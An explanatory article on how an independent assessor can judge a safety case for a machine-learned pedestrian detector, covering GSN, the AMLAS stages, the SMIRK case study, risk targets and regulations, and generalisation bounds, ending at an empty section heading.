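# How far a human assessor can rely on an assurance argument for a machine-learned component

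## What an assurance argument is, and which step a learned component leaves unproved

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices require safety cases, and engineers in rail, defence and aerospace write them too. An assessor, who is a person or team independent of the developer, reads the case and decides whether the argument justifies its claim. Engineers developed the practice for machinery and software designed from a specification, but it now also has to cover learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to example data. Arguments for these components usually leave one step unproved, the step from good behaviour on the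 examples to good behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test record, that establishes a fact people can trust. The argument is the rule for inferring a claim from the evidence or from smaller claims.

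Suppose that a university wants to run a driverless shuttle on its campus. A camera-based detector finds pedestrians, and the shuttle meets 5,000 of them in its path each year. The developer claims that the detector misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000. (At exactly that rate the shuttle would miss one pedestrian every two years, on average.) A very small argument for the claim might run like this:

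- Top claim: on the campus roads, in the weather and at the speeds that the operator has listed, the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian encounter in 10,000.
  - Subclaim A: the detector met this target on test encounters that the developer kept out of training. Evidence: the test record.
  - Subclaim B: the test encounters resemble the ones the shuttle will meet. Evidence: a comparison of the test images with a survey of campus traffic.
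  - Subclaim C: the shuttle runs the same detector that the developer tested. Evidence: version records, and a repeat of the tests on the shuttle's own computer.
- Argument step: a detector that did well on a sample resembling real use will do about as well in real use.

An assessor can check A and C almost mechanically. B requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which resemblances are relevant, and nearly all of the argument step's strength depends on B.

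Real cases run to hundreds of such items, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams, which add no evidence but make a missing link easier to see. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones as "strategies", and evidence as "solutions". Separate symbols hold the context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the scheme behind the definitions above, serves the same purpose with fewer symbols.

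The developer normally writes the case because it has the records. Lee and colleagues propose that government assurance bodies or accredited third parties judge the case, and that a registry keep the accepted versions so that oversight bodies can trace later changes. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) collects review criteria from the GSN standard. The reviewer links every claim to its support, noting unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. The reviewer then considers whether the premises together are convincing enough for the conclusion, and looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong.

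Accepting an assurance argument is a narrower judgement than calling the system "safe". According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the result should state what the system may do, under which conditions, on which evidence and assumptions, and which changes or observations call for restricting the system or validating it again. Accepting the shuttle's case would permit the use of this version of the detector on this campus, but not on the public road outside the gate.

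### How engineers assure conventional software

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the classical procedure in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers look for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and change the design to remove or reduce each one. This process produces requirements, which describe what the system must bring about in the world. A specification then defines how the system will behave to meet those requirements, and programmers implement it.

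The assessor has four things to check. The first is validation, which means checking that a system meeting these requirements would be safe in its environment. The other three are verification tasks, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification meets the requirements, and correctness means that the implementation meets the specification. Innocuity means that any code not derived from the requirements, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

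The assurance argument is easy to make for the shuttle's doors. The requirement is that the shuttle never moves with a door open. The specification is that the controller holds the brakes on whenever either door sensor reads "open". The implementation is a few lines of code, and a competent reader can check that no path through it releases the brakes while a sensor reads "open". This check covers every possible sequence of sensor readings, including those no tester tried.

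A conventional case also has an unproved step at the top, which is the claim that the requirements suit the world the software will operate in. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and no proof shows that the engineers thought of everything. Below the requirements, though, people can in principle check each link without error. This understanding of the software also makes tests more informative. Aircraft software has to fail so rarely that no feasible test campaign could demonstrate the rate by itself, but an assessor who already has good reason to expect no faults can learn a lot from a modest run without failures. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to learned components.

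### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Developers train a pedestrian detector by supervised learning instead of programming it as they would a door controller. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as follows. Developers collect a training set of n pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its correct label. They assume that an unknown function f gives the correct label for any image, y = f(x), and they search for a function h that approximates f. In a neural network, they search by adjusting the weights, often millions of numbers that together determine the output, to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far h's answers are from the labels.

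Training aims for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not used in training. A low loss on the training set does not guarantee this, because a network can fit incidental details of its examples. Developers estimate generalisation by running h on test data that they held back. One high-definition video frame contains over 6 million pixel values, so any test set samples only a tiny part of the images a camera could produce.

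In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) identify two differences between this method and classical assurance. First, the specification is missing. They ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People recognise pedestrians easily but cannot write down rules that cover every case, which is why developers turned to examples. The training set cannot replace the specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set lists some of them, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. Second, people cannot read the weights as reasons. An inspector can follow the door controller's logic line by line, but cannot work out from a printout of the detector's weights why it produces a given output.

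ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lists 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of its verification and testing methods remains usable when either the specification or a readable implementation is missing, giving double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends. Without a specification, about half of each kind remains usable. Without a readable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector lacks both, so the loss is presumably worse, but their table does not include that combination. The figures count methods, so they are a poor guide to how much each method contributes to safety. They do explain why assurance cases for learned components rely so heavily on testing, since most of the methods that remain usable are testing methods. Salay and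 Czarnecki think that partial specifications can make up for some of the loss, though probably not all of it.

A machine-learned component needs explicit requirements as well as data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that machine-learning developers often treat requirements as something the data already contain. This is convenient for common cases, but safety incidents are rare, so the data contain few of them, and developers still have to show that the system controls the risk.

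Generative models are even harder to assure. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what these models can do only after training, that evaluators often have no fixed right answer to compare with, and that an outside supplier may change the model without the system owner's consent. The shuttle's detector is easier to assure because it has one job, its images have correct labels, and its developer decides when to update it.

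### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is an attempt to build a safety case around these gaps. A group at the University of York published it as guidance in 2021 and as a journal article in 2025. It divides the work into six stages, each ending in an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that the developer fills in for the specific component. The article works through an invented detector of stop signs for UK roads, which shows roughly how much the assessor has to accept.

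1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers assign to the component its share of the system's safety requirements. The stop-sign detector, for instance, must correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The assessor has to believe that the earlier hazard analysis, which AMLAS takes in as a stated assumption, found the right requirements. Later work can expose a mistake made there. AMLAS requires a safety analysis of the model's outputs, and any new failure modes go back to the system-level safety assessment. Paterson and colleagues also describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis, where problems that emerged during deployment led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. An assessor who reads the case before deployment does not yet have that second kind of correction.

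2. ML requirements. The team translates the safety requirements into quantities that developers can measure on a model. Here it chooses a mean average precision of at least 0.90 (a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections), and wants that score to hold across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscured signs and damage. The assessor has to believe that a model with this score also meets the safety requirements. That needs an argument of its own, since a combined score can trade misses against false alarms, and Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against over-reliance on a single measure.

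3. Data management. The data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example the images come from Germany, a different camera took them, and the team made up a shortage of heavy rain with synthetic images. The team removes the irrelevant road signs and argues that the two cameras perform comparably. The assessor has to believe that whatever differences remain do not matter.

4. Model learning. Developers train many candidate models, try them on "internal test data", and log why they chose one. The belief needed here is that the type of model, its settings and the process of choosing were suitable. This is the closest AMLAS comes to the rigour of a conventional development process, and it is weak evidence about any particular output.

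5. Model verification. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on verification data that had no part in its development, with difficult but realistic cases over-represented. The assessor has to believe that the model will meet its requirements on inputs that were absent from development.

6. Model deployment. The stop-sign model has to run on a small computer in the vehicle, which stores the weights at lower precision, so the team repeats its tests there. The assessor has to believe that installation has not degraded the model, and that monitoring in service will notice when the conditions of use drift away from the ones the case assumed.

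### From "worked on the test data" to "will work in use"

The unproved step is in stage 5, and the York pattern shows exactly where. The claim that the model satisfies a safety requirement rests partly on test results, which are facts about the verification data. It also rests on a separate claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. The pattern provides for one item of evidence for that claim, a written "verification data justification". The reasons it gives may be very good, but they do not let a reader check the claim in the way that the door controller can be checked. The pattern also allows for formal proofs, which so far work only for limited properties and mostly for small networks. Learning theory offers bounds on the error for unseen inputs, but an assessor would have to defend the assumptions behind them.

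In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its inventors. They made the task as easy as they could: clear daylight, a rural road with no other traffic, and never more than one pedestrian. The case still needed 34 artefacts. One requirement was that the component miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images.

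SMIRK's pedestrian detector missed 0.28% on the internal test data. SMIRK also contains an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike those in training so that the car does not brake for traffic cones. Together, the two networks missed 0.31% on the internal test data and about 3.2%, ten times as much, on the verification data. Both sets used the same simulator, weather and scripted walks, but they differed in the people and some of the non-human objects. The internal test data had two adult figures, while the verification data had a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child. The pedestrian detector by itself missed only 0.18% on the verification data, but the anomaly detector rejected some 2,760 images in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found a pedestrian. The component still passed, since 3.2% is below the 7% limit. But an assessor who had seen only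 the internal results would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of ten for three new figures in an otherwise familiar scene.

The averages also depend on what the test set contains. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in 778 of the 139,526 internal test images. The detector found only 78% of these, and the 169 it missed made up most of its 191 misses at all distances. If one pedestrian image in ten showed a partly hidden person, the same detector would miss about 2.2% of images instead of 0.14%. Any campus with parked vans and hedges will produce such images, and the shuttle's developer cannot learn how often from the network or the test score.

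SMIRK is a demonstrator, and Borg and colleagues say firmly that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. Their 7% is also per image, while the shuttle's 1 in 10,000 is per encounter, during which the camera takes many images. SMIRK's numbers therefore can't be applied to the shuttle, but the shuttle has the same problem, and its target leaves far less room for a tenfold discrepancy.

### Four answers

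People who accept all of this still disagree about what an assessor should do. The York group holds that a structured argument can be enough for a competent reader to reach a justified decision without a proof, provided the developer states every assumption, justifies the data and monitors the system in service. Borg and colleagues claim to have achieved this for SMIRK, but Paterson and colleagues list as an open problem how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective, and the unproved step needs that justification. Others are stricter and accept only statistical evidence. They argue that because nobody can read reasons out of the weights, the assessor should disregard the written argument and count failures over enough encounters from real use. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust the learned component as little as possible and add a guard, a separate and preferably simpler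 component that checks its output or the system's actions and forces a safe response. They concede that a guard which must itself recognise pedestrians may need machine learning too. A last group rejects safety cases altogether. They argue that the people who write one set out to show that the system is safe, so they tend to find what confirms it, and a well-made argument may then persuade the assessor of a conclusion that nobody has seriously tried to refute.

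## Fixing the claim: what must be true, where, and how often it may fail

Whichever of these positions an assessor takes, they start with the wording of the top claim. Nobody can assess "the detector is safe", because no test result would contradict it. The shuttle developer's version, at most 1 missed encounter in 10,000, is much better, but it still leaves open what counts as a miss, in which conditions the rate holds, for how long, and for which version of the software.

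### A claim that evidence could refute

The definition of a miss depends on what the shuttle must do after the detector reports a person. Suppose the shuttle drives at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, and carries standing passengers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in the EU, limits acceleration and braking with standing passengers to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving. At that braking limit, the shuttle needs 6.4 metres to stop, plus another 2.8 metres if the software and brakes take half a second to respond. The developer could therefore define a miss as a person in the shuttle's path whom the detector has not reported by the time the shuttle is 10 metres away. A first report at 7 metres would then be a miss, although an emergency stop would probably still prevent a collision. This strict definition lets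 the developer count misses without waiting for a collision.

The claim needs a separate rule for a person who steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, since no detector could have reported them at 10 metres. The developer might allow the detector a fifth of a second to report the person once they come into view. The claim should also define "pedestrian". The EU regulation lists wheelchair users separately from pedestrians among the road users a vehicle must detect, so a claim about pedestrians could unintentionally leave out wheelchair users.

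With these definitions, the claim might read:

> Version 3.2 of the detector, running on the shuttle's own camera and computer, reports a person in the shuttle's path too late in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. This claim applies during 2027, on the mapped campus roads, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, and at up to 20 km/h.

The claim includes a version number because retraining can change every weight in the network, and test results apply only to the weights that produced them. (The EU rules likewise tie an approval to a software identification number.) It includes an end date because campuses change. A building site may push people onto the road next year, and without an end date, the assessor would have to vouch for the component in traffic that nobody has observed.

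Evidence could now refute the claim. If the claim is true, the shuttle has only about a 1.4% chance of three or more misses in a year, so three misses in a year would count heavily against the claim. This test works only if someone also records the misses that cause no injury.

An average rate can also hide a much higher rate in some situations. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 yearly encounters involve someone stepping out from behind a parked van, and that the detector misses 1 in 250 of these and 1 in 49,000 of the rest. The expected number of misses is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 a year, which matches the claimed rate, yet people stepping out from behind parked vans face 40 times the average risk of being missed. The EU regulation guards against this by requiring the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in every safety-relevant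 scenario. The shuttle's assessor could ask for a separate rate for hidden pedestrians on the same grounds.

### Is one missed pedestrian every two years tolerable?

To judge whether half a miss a year is tolerable, the assessor needs to know what happens to the people the detector misses. The figures below are invented, but a developer should have real ones and be able to defend them.

Suppose only 1 miss in 5 ends in a collision, because people often step aside and a late emergency stop sometimes works. Suppose also that half the collisions injure someone and 1 in 50 kills someone. The shuttle would then hit someone about once every 10 years, injure someone once every 20 years and kill someone once every 500 years.

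One death in 500 years is the rate for a single shuttle. If it runs for 3,000 hours a year, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for a whole driverless vehicle, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Missed pedestrians alone would put the shuttle at about seven times that limit, and failed brakes or collisions with cyclists would add to the rate.

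It makes more sense to run the calculation in the other direction, from the vehicle to the detector. The permitted miss rate per encounter is

p = (R × H × s) / (N × c × d)

where

- R is the permitted number of deaths per hour for the whole vehicle (10⁻⁷);
- H is the hours of operation per year (3,000);
- s is the share of that risk which the designers allot to missed pedestrians (say one half);
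- N is the number of encounters per year (5,000);
- c is the probability that a miss leads to a collision (1 in 5);
- d is the probability that a collision kills (1 in 50).

The result is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 miss in 130,000 encounters. That is 13 times stricter than what the developer claims.

The result is also sensitive to the assumed figures. If only 1 collision in 500 kills, which a low speed and a soft front might achieve, the permitted rate becomes about 1 in 13,000 and the developer's claim is nearly good enough. Even with the higher fatality figure, 1 in 10,000 would be sufficient if a guard stopped the shuttle in 93% of the cases that now end in a collision. Whether the claimed rate is strict enough therefore depends largely on brakes, bumpers and driving speed, and an assessor who receives a miss rate without c and d cannot connect it to harm.

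The regulation lets manufacturers use a measure other than the 10⁻⁷ figure if they can show the absence of "unreasonable risk". It defines this as a higher overall risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. For the campus, the comparison is with a minibus that has a driver. The university's own records probably won't be enough for this comparison. If its minibuses hit someone once every 10 years on average, there would still be a 37% chance that they hit no one in the last 10.

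### What other sectors demand

Airliners have the best-known target, a critical failure rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to the requirement that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, should not be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the 10⁻⁹ figure.

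Driving is far more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby put US road deaths at about 35,000 a year, or a little over 10 per billion miles. At an average of 25 mph, this is roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same order of magnitude as the EU's indicative limit. They also consider a target of 1 death per billion miles for self-driving cars, which they convert to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This seems to be a mistake, because a billion miles at 25 mph takes 40 million hours, which gives a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

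The slip does not affect their argument that the public would not accept even a tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause ten times as many. They also mention Cruise, which lost its licence to run driverless cars in San Francisco after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, though Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted. That is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, or 40 to 400 times stricter than the EU figure. The assessor cannot determine from engineering evidence which of these figures to use. Somebody with the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear has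 to choose, preferably before the test results arrive.

Medical diagnosis tolerates error rates that would be too high for either setting. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The trial behind that decision set in advance a minimum sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the test identifies) of 85%. The system reached about 87%, so it missed roughly 1 in 8 people who had the disease. This can be reasonable when the disease develops slowly, patients come back for another examination, and many of them would otherwise have had none. If the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no such later chance to correct the error. The three sectors also use different units (hours, miles and patients with a disease), so an assessor who borrows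 a rate from one for another has to convert the units and reconsider the consequences of a failure.

### What assessors are now asked to accept

Aviation has so far mainly kept learned components away from the most critical functions. The draft standard ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, covers aircraft and air traffic equipment that uses machine learning. Aviation grades software by the consequences of its failure, from level A for catastrophic ones down to level E for none. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard applies only to level C and below, and the model must have finished learning before it enters service. Developers therefore could not use it to put a neural network in sole charge of a function whose failure would bring down an aircraft. The standard would probably also exclude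 a detector whose missed detections could kill people.

The standard is late. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is writing its own rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation. EASA's list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not yet include it at the end of May 2026. In the meantime, applicants can work from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on which the agency is basing its rules. The guidance covers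 systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but EASA expressly does not promise to approve applicants who follow it.

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The two have the same technical requirements but may differ in who decides whether a vehicle meets them. Under Regulation 185, an authority grants approval, which other participating countries recognise, whereas the global regulation also allows countries to let manufacturers certify themselves, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary. Where manufacturers certify themselves, there may be no independent assessor before the vehicle goes on sale.

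Both texts depend heavily on the safety case. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reported that the system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the January draft prescribed no single performance metric. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a "competent and careful" driver is, and does not presume that any one approach is best. A manufacturer can therefore choose which driver to compare its vehicle with, and an assessor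 will have to judge that choice without an official benchmark.

Two voluntary documents provide some of the detail. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. The FDA has no single equivalent standard and judges each medical device on its own evidence.

| Rule or standard | Who judges | What they see | Number for the learned part |
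|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | National approval authority or its technical service | Safety concept, hazard analysis, validation results, track and road tests | None; indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for the whole vehicle |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Approval authority, or the manufacturer where national law allows | Safety case, audited safety management, test results, reports from service | None; at least as safe as a competent human driver |
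| EASA guidance behind NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Safety assessment, evidence on data and training, human factors | None in general; depends on the system's safety assessment |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Aviation authority | Evidence that the developer met the standard's objectives | Thresholds that follow from the system's requirements |
| UL 4600 | Assessor independent of the developers | Safety case | None |
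| ISO/PAS 8800 | Carmaker and any assessor it engages | Safety argument for the AI component | None; follows from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| FDA device review | FDA reviewers | Intended use, test or clinical results, often a comparison with an older device | None in general; set device by device |

The developer usually proposes the number, so the assessor has to examine how it was derived as well as the evidence that the component meets it. How closely assessors look also varies. Under the EU rules, the authority makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the vehicle's functions implement it. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis but has to open it for inspection.

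The EU rules do set some pass/fail tests for pedestrians. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact, which for the campus shuttle would mean stopping completely. These requirements apply to the whole vehicle in particular scenarios. Passing them shows that the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian, but not how often it will fail to.

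### How vague claims fail

A claimed "failure rate" may leave out missed detections. The EU regulation defines failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault, such as a broken camera. A detector that overlooks someone in a dark coat may have no fault in this sense, since its software and hardware are working as its developers built them. The regulation covers missed detections separately, under "operational safety". A developer could therefore truthfully claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 under the regulation's definition, even if the detector misses one person in 50.

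A definition can also be narrowed to suit the product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves. The tests use a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. If the system cannot detect a crawling toddler, a careless reading would leave the toddler out of the test. An assessor should specify the smallest person who could plausibly be present before asking what the system can detect.

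The manufacturer sets the limits of the operating domain, which the regulation calls the operational design domain, but the vehicle has to recognise them. They include limits on rain, fog, light level, time of day and road markings, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one. A limit that the shuttle cannot sense gives no protection, because the shuttle will keep driving outside the conditions it was tested in. The words "light rain" in the claim for the shuttle have this weakness. The developer could replace them with a reading from a rain sensor, after checking that the detector still works at that reading.

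Some limits on the operating domain cannot be enforced because the shuttle cannot tell when it has crossed them. Suppose the developer excludes pedestrians hidden behind parked vans because the detector is bad at detecting them. The shuttle would have to detect a pedestrian it cannot see to know that it had left its operating domain. It can recognise a parked van, though, so the developer could instead require it to slow to walking pace beside one, or keep it off roads where people park.

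Accuracy figures fail in a less obvious way. If 1 camera image in 1,000 shows a person in the shuttle's path, a detector that never reports anyone is right about 99.9% of the images. Leaving out the empty images helps, but the same miss rate per image can still correspond to very different miss rates per encounter. Suppose a detector misses a person in 7% of images, which is SMIRK's limit, and the shuttle gets too close only if the detector misses the person in five images in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen about once in 600,000 encounters. If whatever hides the person in the first image also hides them in the other four, it would happen about once in 14. The developer's 1 in 10,000 lies between these rates, so the per-image figure cannot show whether the detector fails more or less often than that. To find out, the developer has to test complete encounters, from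 the moment a person comes into view until the shuttle has stopped or passed.

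## What learning theory guarantees about unseen inputs

Suppose the developer records 100,000 complete encounters and trains the detector until it reports every person in the recordings in time. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what this implies about encounters outside the recordings. Its theorems all need assumptions, and for networks of practical size the error rates they guarantee are far above the shuttle's target. They therefore do not supply the proof that is missing from assurance arguments for learned components.

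### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

People who call a trained network unverifiable may mean any of these:

- No finite set of examples proves anything about other inputs unless somebody adds an assumption.
- A proof exists, but only on the assumption that future inputs come from the same source as the examples.
- A proof exists on that assumption, but the error rate it guarantees is too high to be useful.

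The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, make the need for an assumption precise. In a small example, a camera records only four yes-or-no facts about a scene, so 16 scenes are possible. The developer has labelled 12 of them "person" or "no person". There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a detector answers for those four scenes, it gets two right on average across the 16 labellings, as a coin toss would, so no training method can improve that average.

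Real labels follow regularities. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian after a few pixels change, for example, and networks work because the world has many regularities of this kind. The theorems therefore don't imply that a trained detector will fail, but they do imply that trust in its answers on untested inputs rests partly on a belief about the world that the examples alone cannot establish.

Most of learning theory relies on a single assumption about sampling rather than on beliefs about pedestrians. It treats the training examples and all future inputs as independent random draws from one unchanging distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Video frames from the same encounter are not independent, so each example has to be a whole encounter. At 5,000 encounters a year, one shuttle would need 20 years to record 100,000 of them, and a campus hardly stays the same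 for that long.

### Bounds from the capacity of the model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalisation bound as an upper limit on a model's true error that holds with high probability. The true error is the probability of a mistake on a new input, and the training error is the share of mistakes on the n training examples. The general form is

true error ≤ training error + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

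where ε is an allowance that shrinks as n grows, and δ is the accepted chance that the sample was too unrepresentative for the limit to hold. With δ = 0.05, the limit has 95% confidence.

The simplest case is a detector that somebody chose before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on the n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 100,000 examples, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.4 percentage points is therefore at most 5%.

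Training invalidates this calculation because it selects a detector that did well on these very examples, and among many candidates some do well by luck. If training selects from M candidates, the mathematician can add up the M probabilities of being misled. Setting the total equal to δ gives

ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With n = 100,000, ε is about 10.5, which guarantees an error of at most 1,050%. Theorists call a bound of 100% or more "vacuous" because every detector satisfies it, even one that is always wrong.

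Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of candidates with a measure of what the candidates can do. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of suitably placed inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper, d is 3. A line can separate any subset of three points that do not lie in a row, but for any four points there is some labelling that no line can produce. A standard bound for n ≥ d is

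true error ≤ training error + √(2d ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where e is about 2.718. If d is small compared with n, the candidates could not have fitted arbitrary labels, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. With d = 3 and n = 100,000 the allowance is about 3%. (Sharper versions exist for models that make no training errors.) When d reaches n, the allowance exceeds 100%. The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so a network with a million weights is far past that point. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

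A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error will be loose for networks that generalise well, however carefully it is derived, because the same architecture can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new inputs. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, trained six-layer networks to read digits in photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty that pushed apart the networks' internal representations of images with the same label. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but accuracy on new images fell towards 10%, the chance level for ten digits. A bound that cannot distinguish these networks from ones that generalise has to allow for near-chance accuracy in both cases.

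### The PAC-Bayes bound, worked for the shuttle

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training moved the network from a starting point that the developer fixed beforehand. They usually apply to a probability distribution over networks, which the developer can create by adding random noise to the weights. One widely used version is

kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

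where

- P, the prior, is a distribution over networks that the developer chose without using the n examples;
- Q, the posterior, is the distribution over networks after training;
- KL(Q, P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q, which is zero if training changed nothing and grows as Q moves away from P;
- q is the average training error of networks drawn from Q;
- p is their average true error, which nobody knows;
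- kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a measure of the distance between the two error rates;
- n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

With n = 100,000 encounters, no training errors, KL(Q, P) = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2 × 316 / 0.05), or about 9.4, and the right-hand side is 5,009.4 / 100,000 = 0.0501. Since q = 0, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − p), so the true error p is at most 1 − e^(−0.0501), or about 4.9%.

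The 4.9% bound is about 490 times the shuttle's target of 0.01%. The shuttle could miss 4.9% of its 5,000 yearly encounters, about 244 people, without exceeding the bound, though the bound does not predict that it will. The looser square-root form of the theorem, which Bazinet and colleagues print, would give 15.8% for the same inputs.

A KL of 5,000 is modest. If Q consists of a single network to which P gave probability 2^−k, then KL is k × ln 2, so 5,000 corresponds to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The 4.9% bound therefore applies to a detector whose training added only about 900 bytes of information to the prior. For the bound to reach 1 in 10,000 with the same number of encounters, KL would have to be below about 0.56, less than one bit. If KL stayed at 5,000, the developer would need about 50 million encounters without an error, which would take one shuttle about 10,000 years of driving.

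A developer can legitimately make KL small by training the prior on some of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network on 60 or 70% of the training images, and the remaining training changed it so little that KL was only about 1.6. The bound was 14.0%, fairly close to the 11.3% error that these noisy networks made on test images. But almost all the learning happened before the images in the bound were used, so those images served mainly to check a finished network, much as a held-out test does.

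### How tight the bounds have become

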